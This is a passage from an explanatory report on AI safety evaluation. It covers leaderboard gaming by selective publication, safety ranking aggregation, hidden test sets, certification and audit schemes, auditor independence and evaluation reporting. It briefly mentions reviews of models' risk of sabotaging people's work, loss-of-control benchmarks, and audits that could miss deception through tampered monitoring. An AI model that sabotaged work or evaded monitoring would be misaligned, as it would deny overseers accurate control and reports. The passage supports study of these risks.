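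If the variants' true scores differ with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 50 gains about 47 points, about 43 of which reflect voters' real preference for that variant. LMArena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That argument is fair for customers if the variant on the leaderboard is the one on sale, which the site did not guarantee, according to the audit. A rival that submitted only one model is still at a disadvantage. In one of the audit's simulations, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could test in private.

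Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on the live site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operator they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. LMArena replies that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score can make the noise look like a lead. Arena's ranks take the intervals into account, so the effect should be smaller for readers who look at ranks instead of scores. The experiment covered only two pairs of models, too few to show how large the gain usually is.

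Testing on Arena also gives developers data they can train on. A developer that hosts its own model can collect every prompt the model receives, while one whose model is hosted elsewhere may have to ask Arena for a 20% share. By the audit's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source ones. LMArena complained that the audit had put the open share at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The audit's two open groups now add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

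To estimate how much Arena data helps a model, the team trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. They compared each with one of Meta's small models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. On MMLU, an exam in general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes, and the doubled win rate is a poor predictor of any model's Arena score. Still, the two sets of results show that a model can get much better at Arena-style prompts without doing better on general knowledge.

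Arena also stops showing older models. By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost disappeared from battles, although the operator listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to disappear (88–89%) than proprietary ones (80%). Singh and colleagues simulated four models competing while the mix of tasks changed, and retiring one of them halfway through changed the ranking. They invented the win rates, so the simulation shows that retiring models can distort a ranking, but not how much it distorted Arena's.

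In its reply, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly and to state in its policy that every developer may test several variants. It also said that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for much more: they wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. Under LMArena's plan, a developer that tests exactly ten variants gets no label. Fresh votes reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck, but three-fifths of that part remains if the site pools 2,000 of them with 3,000 old ones.

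The operator, now called Arena, still hosts the reply, which describes these changes as preliminary plans. The abstract of the audit, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, no longer names any company in the version that appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It now describes one provider that tested 27 private variants and then made one model public, which ranked second.

### The best of ten runs

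The same selection effect can occur on any leaderboard that accepts developers' own results. Suppose that model A's true rate of unsafe answers is 6%. Its developer runs the buyer's test ten times, with 500 fresh requests of the same kind each time, and sends in only the best result. The best of ten independent runs is on average about 1.54 standard errors below the true rate, and the standard error for A is 1.06 points, so the developer can expect to report

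6% − 1.54 × 1.06 ≈ 4.4%.

Model A is now ahead of model B, which was run once and scored 5%, although neither model has changed. A single run of A has roughly a 15% chance of producing fewer than B's 25 unsafe answers. With ten runs, the chance that at least one does so is about 80%.

The developer may not need new requests. Repeating the same 500 works just as well if A is equally likely to fail on every request, but it doesn't work at all if A always fails on the same 30.

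Giving both developers ten runs would restore the order on average, with B at about 3.5%. Both scores would still be below the true rates, which matters to anyone who sets a limit. A model with a true rate of 8% might exceed a buyer's limit, but its best run out of ten would show about 6.1% and could pass.

Fixing this takes little extra work. The developer can publish all ten runs, whose average is a better estimate than any one of them, or pick a favourite version, run it again on new requests, and publish only that new run. Either way, the leaderboard's operators have to require it.

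### What safety rankings rank

Published safety rankings differ in what they rank, and some don't rank models at all. MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chatbots with AILuminate, a benchmark it released in December 2024 with hazardous prompts in twelve categories. The five grades run from Poor to Excellent. A chatbot is Excellent if it answers fewer than 0.1% of prompts unsafely. The other grades depend on how its rate of unsafe answers compares with that of reference models, which are small open-weight models with good safety results. A chatbot is Good if its rate is between half and one and a half times the reference rate, and Fair if it is up to three times that rate.

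The choice of reference models affects every model's grade. If the reference rate were 3.5%, model B at 5% would be Good and model A at 6% would be Fair, even though 500 answers are too few to distinguish the two reliably. If the rate were 4.5%, both would be Good. AILuminate uses thousands of prompts, so chance matters less than in this example, but any boundary between grades will separate some models that are nearly alike. A model's grade can also drop without the model getting worse if MLCommons switches to safer reference models.

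The nonprofits FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute publish tables that measure different things. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) describes the first as a ranking of how well safeguards withstand attack and the second as an assessment of companies' safety practices and governance. A company with careful governance could do well in the second table and badly in the first if attackers can easily get round its model's safeguards. A newspaper that calls the top entry in either table "the safest AI" leaves out the most important part, which is what the table measures.

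Emmerson and colleagues built another ranking, the Systemic Risk Index, which covers 18 models. They group 19 public benchmarks under four risks from the European Union's code of practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Models may have memorised public test items, so they do not score answers to the original wording. They reword each item, change its tone or framing, ask the model to reconsider its answer, and place the request in an invented workplace with documents and a conversation history.

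Rewriting an item can change what it tests. A human rater compared 96 rewritten items with their originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. In a sample of 16 manipulation items that the researchers had reworded or changed in tone, only half did.

The Index gives each model or company a grade from F− to A+ for each risk. Some of these grades are based on much less evidence than their titles suggest. The loss-of-control grade comes from a single benchmark of forced-choice questions about, for example, whether the model wants power or survival. Good answers to such questions are weak evidence that people could shut the model down. Company grades also depend on which of the company's models are included. Meta's grade is based on Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

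To their credit, the researchers let readers open each grade and see the benchmarks behind it. They also asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent.

### How an aggregate can reverse an order

Every overall score depends on a rule for combining results, and a different rule can produce a different winner. Suppose that 400 of the buyer's 500 requests concern fraud and 100 concern weapons:

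| | Fraud (400 requests) | Weapons (100 requests) | All requests counted equally | Both subjects counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 28 unsafe (7%) | 2 unsafe (2%) | 6% | 4.5% |
| Model B | 15 unsafe (3.75%) | 10 unsafe (10%) | 5% | 6.9% |

Model B ranks first if every request is weighted equally, but model A ranks first if the two subjects are weighted equally. Statistics can't determine which weighting is right. A bank would sensibly look at the fraud column, and a government worried about weapons would ignore the average.

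The Systemic Risk Index lets readers switch between a model's average score and its worst-case score, which keeps only the lowest result for each item across its rewritten versions. Llama 3.1 8B leads Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash by 72.42 to 72.31 on the average score, a difference too small to be meaningful, but Qwen leads by 49.28 to 35.83 on the worst-case score. The worst-case ranking is more useful to someone who expects attackers to try several wordings.

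Worst-case scores need careful reading, though, because taking the lowest of several results lets random slips add up, as they do over repeated attempts at one request. If model A had an independent 6% chance of giving an unsafe answer under each of five conditions, its score would fall from 94 to 73 even if no wording were more dangerous than the others. Across the 18 models, the worst-case score was 15 to 37 points below the average, and some of that drop probably comes from such randomness.

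Readers can also choose how much a model's general capability counts against it. The formula is

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w,

where s is the safety score, c is the model's result on a general capability index, and w is the weight that the reader sets. The idea is reasonable, since a harmful answer from a more capable model may do more damage. Suppose that A and B have safety scores of 94 and 95 and capability scores of 40 and 50. With w at 0, B is ahead. With w at 0.1, A leads by 89.9 to 89.1. With w at 1, safety drops out of the formula and the least capable model ranks first.

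A slider like this shows readers how much a ranking depends on someone's judgement. It also lets a company's marketing department find the setting that ranks its model first, so anyone who quotes a rank from such a dashboard should also quote the settings.

### Hidden test data

An operator can stop developers from training on the test by keeping the questions secret. AITE, NIST's voluntary testing programme, works this way. Outside organisations supply datasets that nobody else can get, developers submit models, and NIST tests the models on the data in a closed environment. NIST (2026) published a road map for the programme on 24 July, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August as the start of the evaluation period. NIST plans to start with very few models and expand in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests.

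The first three tests involve interpreting images. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons), 10,000 on variants in the human genome and 3,000 on public safety events. These tests measure usefulness, not safety, but safety testers could copy their design.

Secrecy would also let them test models on material too dangerous to publish, such as a list of weapons questions with correct answers. NIST hopes to make the system secure enough for sensitive but unclassified government information.

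Secrecy alone does not prevent selective publication. A developer who could submit ten versions to a hidden test and withdraw nine would still have the same advantage. NIST addresses this separately by posting the results of all submitted systems and naming the organisations that submitted them. Its leaderboard will also show the uncertainty of each score. Together, these rules address the main complaint against Arena, and other leaderboards could adopt them without hiding any data.

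The questions also stay secret only if the tester controls the computers that run the model. When a tester sends them to a developer's servers, as Arena does for many models, the developer can store them. Hidden tests are therefore harder to arrange for commercial models whose developers won't give testers a copy.

The protection also prevents outsiders from checking the test. Researchers found the mistakes in the customer-service benchmark described earlier because they could read its tasks and answer key. With hidden data, they can't look for wrong answers, near-duplicate questions or a narrow choice of topics. They also can't see whether a dataset suits one developer's model particularly well, or tell from the scores whether an organisation that supplied a dataset has trained a model on it. Readers have to trust NIST and the data providers on these points.

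Operators can keep test items hidden and still allow some outside scrutiny. NIST publishes a test plan for each dataset, so outsiders can criticise the method, though not the items. MLCommons releases a practice set of AILuminate prompts and keeps a similar set hidden for the official test. The practice set shows both outsiders and developers what kind of question to expect, and the ArenaHard experiment suggests that training on similar prompts can raise a score a good deal. It would be safer to let a few independent reviewers inspect the hidden items under a confidentiality agreement, and readers would then not have to rely on the operator alone.

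### What leaderboards do well

Leaderboards are still useful because they are quick to read. A journalist or a small company can't run 500 hazardous requests through 18 models, let alone check the grading, but can read a table in a minute. Singh and colleagues criticize Arena but also credit it with giving many people access to new models and a say in which ones are good. Arena's users also submit new prompts every day, so it should saturate more slowly than a fixed benchmark.

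A ranking is also most reliable where the differences are large. On the Systemic Risk Index's worst-case score, Claude Haiku 4.5 has 73 points and Mistral Small 4 has 16. Picking the best of ten runs would not close this gap, and a buyer could reasonably drop the lower-scoring model from a shortlist before paying for any tests. But public attention goes to first place, where the gaps are usually smallest.

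Public results also put pressure on developers. A safety team has a better case for more time or money when customers can see that a competitor scored higher, and a company can't easily dismiss a poor grade if its rivals took the same test. This pressure exists only because developers care about their rank, so any leaderboard that creates it also gives them a reason to game the test.

MLCommons claims that shared benchmarks have sped up improvement because competitors work on the same problem and can see who is ahead. This is plausible for its earlier benchmarks, which measured how fast computers train and run AI models, because a machine that finishes the task sooner is faster at that task. The claim is less certain for safety. A model that refuses more of a benchmark's hazardous prompts may have become more cautious in general, or it may have learned to recognise that kind of prompt. To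 find out which, evaluators have to test the model on requests that look nothing like those in the benchmark.

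## Certification and audit

Buyers may rely on a certificate long after the test, so a certifier has less freedom to change its method than a leaderboard operator, which can publish a new table the next month. Certification schemes try to prevent bad decisions by having different people write the requirement, run the test and decide on the result.

### From application to withdrawal

Suppose an industry association wants to certify chatbots that give at most 7% unsafe answers. The association becomes the scheme owner, which means it writes the rules and keeps them up to date. The rules must cover which products qualify, which protocol laboratories use, how they treat uncertainty, and how often products are rechecked. The association doesn't need to test or certify anything itself.

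Model A's certification follows ISO/IEC 17065 (2012), the international standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. The developer applies to a certification body and agrees to report later changes to the product. The certification body checks its own competence to assess a chatbot and then gathers evidence, often by sending the product to a laboratory.

The laboratory works under ISO/IEC 17025 (2017), the standard for testing and calibration laboratories. It has to show that its method suits the purpose, identify exactly what it tested, and estimate the uncertainty of the result. It must also agree on the decision rule with the customer beforehand, unless the scheme already contains one.

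A laboratory that tests a chatbot usually sends requests to the developer's servers and can't see which model answers. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes switch to a weaker version when their servers are overloaded, or update a model in the middle of an evaluation, without telling the evaluators. A certification scheme for chatbots would need a way to confirm which model is answering, such as a statistical signature of its answers.

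Someone who took no part in the testing then reviews the evidence and decides whether to certify model A. If it passes, the certification body issues a certificate that names the model and the scheme, and adds the model to its list of certified products. An accreditation body checks the laboratory and the certification body separately, and rechecks them at intervals.

After issuing a certificate, the certification body continues to check the product, which is called surveillance. A certifier of toasters may buy one in a shop and test it again. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent is to open an ordinary customer account and send new requests from it without telling the developer. If the chatbot now gives too many unsafe answers, the certification body can suspend the certificate while the developer fixes the problem, restrict it to certain versions, or withdraw it. Few buyers look up a certificate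 a second time, so they have to be told about a withdrawal.

### Companies, products and opinions

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governing how organisations develop and use AI. To certify a company against it, an auditor reads documents, interviews staff and samples records.

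BSI, the British Standards Institution, is the UK's national standards body and also sells certification. According to a slide in its *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), ISO/IEC 42001 sets process-level requirements for the design and testing of each AI system, with controls that the company can select. Model A's developer could earn the certificate by testing regularly for unsafe answers and following up on the results, whether the rate was 6% or 16%. The buyer would learn that someone at the company is responsible for catching unsafe answers, but not how often the model gives them.

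Bodies that certify management systems work under ISO/IEC 17021-1 instead of 17065. In July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 added requirements for those that audit AI management systems, as Quinn (2025) reports. Mark Thirwell of BSI presented it as protection against "a 'wild west' of unchecked providers", in National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers*. BSI has a commercial interest in keeping unchecked competitors out, though the concern is reasonable. The new standard also applies to the model only indirectly, because the accreditor checks the certifier, the certifier checks the company's management, and the management checks the model.

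An audit can also end in an opinion instead of a certificate. A financial auditor examines a company's claims and reports how well the evidence supports them, noting any reservations. Accountants distinguish limited assurance, which roughly means the auditor found nothing wrong, from reasonable assurance, which takes more work and supports a positive statement that the accounts are right in all important respects.

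An auditor's opinion can cover questions that have no numerical limit, such as whether a developer followed its own release policy. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion that no laboratory could certify, in which the auditor agrees with the company that its models currently pose a low risk. Such a conclusion depends more on the auditor's judgement than a count of unsafe answers does, so readers have more reason to ask who the auditor is and who paid for the audit.

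### BSI's three schemes

BSI announced three AI assessment schemes on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes the evidence and the result for each:

| Scheme | What BSI examines | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric systems | Technical documentation, the provider's quality management system and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets | For now, help with preparing for an assessment under EU law; later, a certificate for the documentation and an attestation for the quality system |
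| Applications built on large language models | The finished application's answers, for example their correctness, consistency with the facts and toxicity | An independent evaluation with strengths and areas for improvement |
| AI risk management | How well the provider identifies, controls and manages the risks of one product | A certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust |

Only the risk management scheme currently leads to a certificate. The biometric scheme is a pilot until BSI is designated to issue certificates under the EU's AI Act, although BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* already advertises "Accredited CE certification". BSI is accredited for this work, which shows its competence but does not give it the legal power to issue the certificate.

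The language model scheme is the closest to the buyer's test, because BSI sends inputs to the finished application and measures the outputs. BSI then issues a report but no certificate. That may well be the right choice, since certification requires a limit and there is no agreed limit for toxicity.

The criteria for the risk management certificate come from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894. Both offer guidance on what an organisation should consider, but neither sets a maximum level of risk for a product. BSI has to turn this guidance into requirements before it can certify a product, and a buyer should ask to see those requirements. Model A could pass if its developer had found the 6%, judged it acceptable and written down why.

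The labels do little to distinguish the schemes. BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an overview of its services, lists all three schemes under "Assessment". It lists an older performance test under "Get Certified", although that test results in a "BSI Confirmation Letter", according to BSI (2025). Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* calls the mark that a facial recognition company earned from a BSI performance review a "certification", and calls the same company's ISO 42001 certificate an "accreditation".

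mobiFlip's *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (2026) reports that Germany's TÜV inspection companies plan a joint programme for 2027 with three certificates. The AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements outside high-risk uses. AI Risk Coverage uses documents and site visits to check how a provider limits the risks of a particular use. AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties, such as how the system copes with unexpected inputs. A buyer worried about unsafe answers would want AI Assurance, but would still need to know which properties TÜV tested.

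### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced AI developers. Each level gives auditors more time and deeper access, so they can support stronger conclusions and take less on trust:

| Level | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditors could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of one system, plus a little non-public information about it | No evidence, in three weeks of tests, that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
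| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to the inner workings of key systems, internal safety documents, and staff in several departments | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in systems that the auditors didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of full access to all models, with authority to examine any decision | No undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
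| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware, records and premises, including unannounced inspections by independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even if it tried to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Audits at AAL-1 already exist. According to Brundage and colleagues, one of the first examples was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought both might be ready in 2027 with enough investment. They also call the cost estimates highly uncertain.

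For the buyer in the example, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. At AAL-1, an auditor could send the 500 requests to model A and count the unsafe answers, but would largely have to take the developer's word that customers get the same model. At AAL-2, the auditor checks this and can also repeat some of the developer's own tests, which may reveal that the developer ran ten tests and reported the best result.

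A level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could find with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. Companies will probably advertise "AAL-2" as if it were a safety grade, so they should have to quote the audit's conclusion wherever they quote the level.

The framework still lacks evidence that auditors with more access reach better conclusions. Brundage and colleagues call their levels preliminary sketches and suggest measuring whether auditors who see the same evidence agree. Financial auditors have deep access to a company's books, but Brundage and colleagues concede that these auditors have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

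### Deciding on a pass

If the scheme only compares the observed rate with the 7% limit, models A and B both get a certificate, because they gave 30 and 25 unsafe answers and the maximum is 35.

This rule passes a fair number of products that are over the limit. A system with a true rate of 8% gives 40 unsafe answers per 500 requests on average, but the count varies from one set of requests to another. If every request carries the same independent risk, the binomial formula gives the system about a 23% chance of producing 35 or fewer unsafe answers.

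A stricter rule requires the tester to be fairly sure that the true rate is below the limit. The scheme could demand that the one-sided 95% upper bound be under 7%:

observed rate + 1.645 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / 500) < 7%.

For model B the bound is 5% + 1.6 points = 6.6%, so B passes. For model A it is 6% + 1.7 points = 7.7%, so A fails. The highest count that passes is 26. The two rules give these chances of a pass:

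| True rate of unsafe answers | Observed rate at most 7% | Upper bound under 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 63% |
| 6% | 85% | 26% |
| 7% | 54% | 6% |
| 8% | 23% | 1% |

The stricter rule nearly always stops the 8% system, but it also fails the 6% system, which meets the requirement, about three times in four. Users bear most of the risk of a wrong decision under the lenient rule, and developers bear most of it under the strict one. Which rule is fairer depends on the harm. A scheme for weapons questions should probably be strict, while one for rude language can tolerate some mistakes.

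More requests reduce both kinds of error. With roughly 3,800 requests instead of 500, a system with a true rate of 6% would pass the strict rule about 80% of the time, while one at 8% would almost never pass. Extra requests cost little compared with an audit, unless experts have to write and grade each one.

As with confidence intervals, the choice of formula affects the result. Wilson's method and the exact binomial method both lower the highest passing count from 26 to 25. Model B still passes, exactly at the limit, but a system with a true rate of 6% now passes only 20% of the time. The scheme owner therefore has to name the formula in the rules.

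Developers can pick the best of several runs to gain a certificate, just as they can to raise a leaderboard score. If a developer submits the 8% system to the lenient test three times with new requests, at one laboratory or at several, its chance of passing at least once rises from 23% to about 55%. A register of all attempts would prevent this if developers had to report each test before seeing the result.

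### When the client picks the auditor

These calculations assume that the laboratory counts honestly. Brundage and colleagues report that AI evaluators get most of their funding from philanthropy and from the companies they assess. Developers take part in assessments voluntarily, negotiate confidential contracts and decide how much access to grant. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer depends on that developer's goodwill for access to its next model.

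Under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, payment should not depend on the result. This rules out paying an auditor for a favourable result, but an auditor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a two-year randomised experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and 473 industrial plants. Plants in the control group chose and paid their own environmental auditors, as before. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

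Auditors in the control group, who worked under the old system, missed most violations. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the new arrangements, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reduction.

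Some of this applies to AI. The developer chooses the evaluator, the result is a number near a limit, and a favourable number helps both sides. But the remedy depended on repeat measurements, which work only for things a second person can measure. A second laboratory can send model A another 500 requests, but it can't easily repeat an auditor's judgement that a company has a good safety culture. Gujarat also had many auditors who could do the same job, and a regulator with power over the plants. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show what random assignment would achieve on its own.

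Weak certificates can mislead people, because they may attract less trustworthy companies. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, checked the holders of online trust seals against safety ratings for about half a million popular websites. The ratings came from automated tests that, for example, downloaded a site's software and signed up for its mailing list to see how much spam arrived. Of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without that seal. The gap remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites.

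He attributes this to adverse selection. A dubious site gains more from a seal than a famous one that people already trust, so a seal that is easy to get will especially attract dubious sites. The study is observational, and TRUSTe's seal was about privacy practices, which don't fully match what the safety ratings measured. But AI companies with poor reputations have the same incentive to seek outside validation. In a survey cited by BSI and reported by Biometric Update, 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them.

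The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested a certifier directly. *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how GAO staff invented four companies and submitted 20 fictitious products for Energy Star, the government's label for energy-efficient goods. The programme approved 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. It rejected two and did not respond on the other three.

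Energy Star relied largely on manufacturers' own declarations at the time, so the test shows the risk of accepting unchecked paperwork, not a weakness in independent laboratories. It also can't show how often real manufacturers lied, because its twenty products came from invented companies. The government later required testing in accredited laboratories and third-party certification.

GAO's method may be more useful for AI than its result. A scheme owner could take an open-weight model, train it to give unsafe answers to 15% of requests, and submit it to certification bodies under an invented name. The model would almost never pass an honest test of 500 requests under either decision rule. A few such submissions a year would cost little and would catch certifiers that approve products without testing them properly.

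### Paying and choosing differently

Reform proposals try to stop developers from choosing their auditors, paying them directly, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these proposals in a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign auditors to audits as a neutral go-between. This resembles the arrangement in Gujarat, although the memo proposes neutral assignment without requiring a lottery.

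Pooled funding removes the auditor's fear of losing a client. At the prices in the AAL proposal, auditing ten developers once a year at AAL-1 would cost $3 million to $6 million a year in total, which is very little for this industry. But a fixed fee also rewards an auditor for doing as little as possible, so the pool would have to pay for repeat tests too. Edelman found that an easy seal attracts weak companies, but a demanding audit gives them a reason to stay away, so if the pool is opt-in, the developers who most need outside scrutiny may never join.

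Random assignment requires enough auditors who can replace one another. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time for specialised organisations that test frontier AI for safety, and very few of those can assess whether a model could help someone build biological weapons. A new auditor also spends the first weeks learning how the company works, while AAL-3 requires an engagement of several years. A sensible compromise would be to assign a lead auditor for a single non-renewable term of, say, three years.

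Accreditation would keep out incompetent audit firms. Brundage and colleagues want graded credentials for auditors, with special endorsements for fields such as biosecurity. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that would inspect audits and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the Enron accounting scandal.

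However, small firms may not be able to afford the process, and rules written too early could lock in poor methods. Conflicts of interest have also persisted in financial auditing since that board began its work. A public body brings political risks too. The Federation of American Scientists' memo warns of growing partisan influence on US agencies, and a clearinghouse under direct government oversight would be exposed to the same pressure.

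An audit's scope can undo all of these reforms if it is too narrow. An honest, well-paid auditor who may examine only the 500 plain requests will miss what an attacker could achieve by rewording them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Its example is a New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

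Repeat tests seem the best place to start, because a scheme owner can introduce them without a new law. A single repeat proves little. If a laboratory reports 25 unsafe answers for a model with a true rate of 8%, a second laboratory will find about 40, and chance could just about explain the difference. If ten of the first laboratory's reports show gaps that large, chance is no longer a credible explanation. An accreditor could also look for the pattern found in Gujarat, where suspiciously many results fell just below the limit.

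### Certifying a model that keeps changing

Even an accurate certificate describes a model at one moment. If the developer updates the model every month, customers may be using a different version before the certification body finishes its review, so the certificate may already be out of date when it is issued.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should check each part of a system as often as it changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new release or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Automated tests of the model's behaviour should run continuously, because settings and filters can change on any day. The certifier could then keep the certificate "live" by flagging or downgrading it when the model version or a safeguard changes.

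Aviation companies must apply to amend their certificate when changes mean that they no longer meet its requirements. AI companies change their products much more often, though, and the field has not agreed how big a change must be to require a new certificate. Developers also know about most changes before outsiders do. Outsiders can run automated checks for changes in a model's "fingerprint", its typical pattern of answers, but these can at best show that something has changed, not whether the change matters.

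Continuous testing also needs its own decision rule. Suppose model B's true rate stays at 5% and a laboratory sends it 500 new requests every month. Under the strict rule, B fails in 37% of months, so it is almost certain to lose its certificate within a year. Under the lenient rule, it has about a one-in-five chance of failing at least once in the year.

Pooling the last six months gives 3,000 requests, enough that model B would almost never fail the strict rule by chance. But pooling can hide a sudden change. If an update doubles B's rate to 10%, the six-month average after the first month is only about 5.8%, which still passes.

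A scheme could use both the pooled result, to decide whether model B keeps its certificate, and the monthly results, with more than 35 unsafe answers in any single month triggering a review. If the rate of unsafe answers doubled, the first month's result would trigger a review about 99% of the time. About 2% of ordinary months would trigger one by mistake. Customers could still be using a bad update for up to a month before anyone noticed, so for the most serious harms the developer should have to pass the test before release.

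## What an evaluation report must contain

Certifiers, leaderboard operators and buyers may rely on an evaluation report without having taken part in the test. The report should therefore contain enough information for a competent outsider, using the report alone, to judge whether the results support the claim, repeat the run, and recompute the score under a different scoring rule.

For model A, the count of 30 unsafe answers is too little for any of this. A usable report would also need entries like these:

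| Field | Entry for model A | What a stranger can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The exact version name and the date of the run | Whether customers still get the same model |
| Access | The developer's programming interface, with web search off and safeguards on | Whether the result applies to the chat app |
| Protocol | Version 1.2, with the harness and grading scheme | How to repeat the run |
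| Items | 400 requests about fraud and 100 about weapons, with a sample of each | Whether the test fits the claim |
| Elicitation | One attempt per request, no rewording | How much worse a determined attacker could make the result |
| Raw counts | 28 unsafe answers on fraud and 2 on weapons | The score under a different weighting |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 3.9% to 8.1%, with the formula | Whether the true rate could be above 7% |
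| Deviations | The tester changed the grading model halfway and regraded everything | Whether the tester followed the protocol |
| Exclusions | None | Whether the tester dropped any answers |
| Funding | The developer paid a fee fixed in advance | Who gains from a low count |

The rule recorded in the exclusions field can determine whether a model passes. Suppose 80 of model A's answers never arrived because of server errors. If the tester drops those requests, A has 30 unsafe answers out of 420, or 7.1%, which is over the buyer's limit. If the tester counts them as safe, A stays at 6%. Either rule is defensible, but the reader has to know which one the tester used.

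The access field matters because a model can behave differently depending on how people access it. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* compared GPT-5.3 Instant on the ChatGPT website and through OpenAI's API, with web search on and off. The researchers sent 401 prompts three times under each condition. Accuracy differed by two or three points between the website and the API, but turning on search lowered it by up to eight points and, on one benchmark, reversed which of the two did better. The model also refused some prompts in one setting and answered them in another. The study covered one model over one week, so the gaps may be larger or smaller for other models.

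Missing details can also make two published scores impossible to compare. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. One tester had used the benchmark's official harness and the other a custom one, and the official harness had since changed version. Neither report gave enough information to tell which score to cite.

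### The STREAM criteria

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They revised their draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A reader gives each criterion one point if the report satisfies it, half a point if it meets a stated minimum, and zero otherwise. All the information has to be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for a human comparison score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

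Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had also worked on STREAM. Two of them scored most of the tests separately, then all three settled the disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. The developers published these reports in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the scores measure ordinary practice at the time rather than compliance with a known standard.

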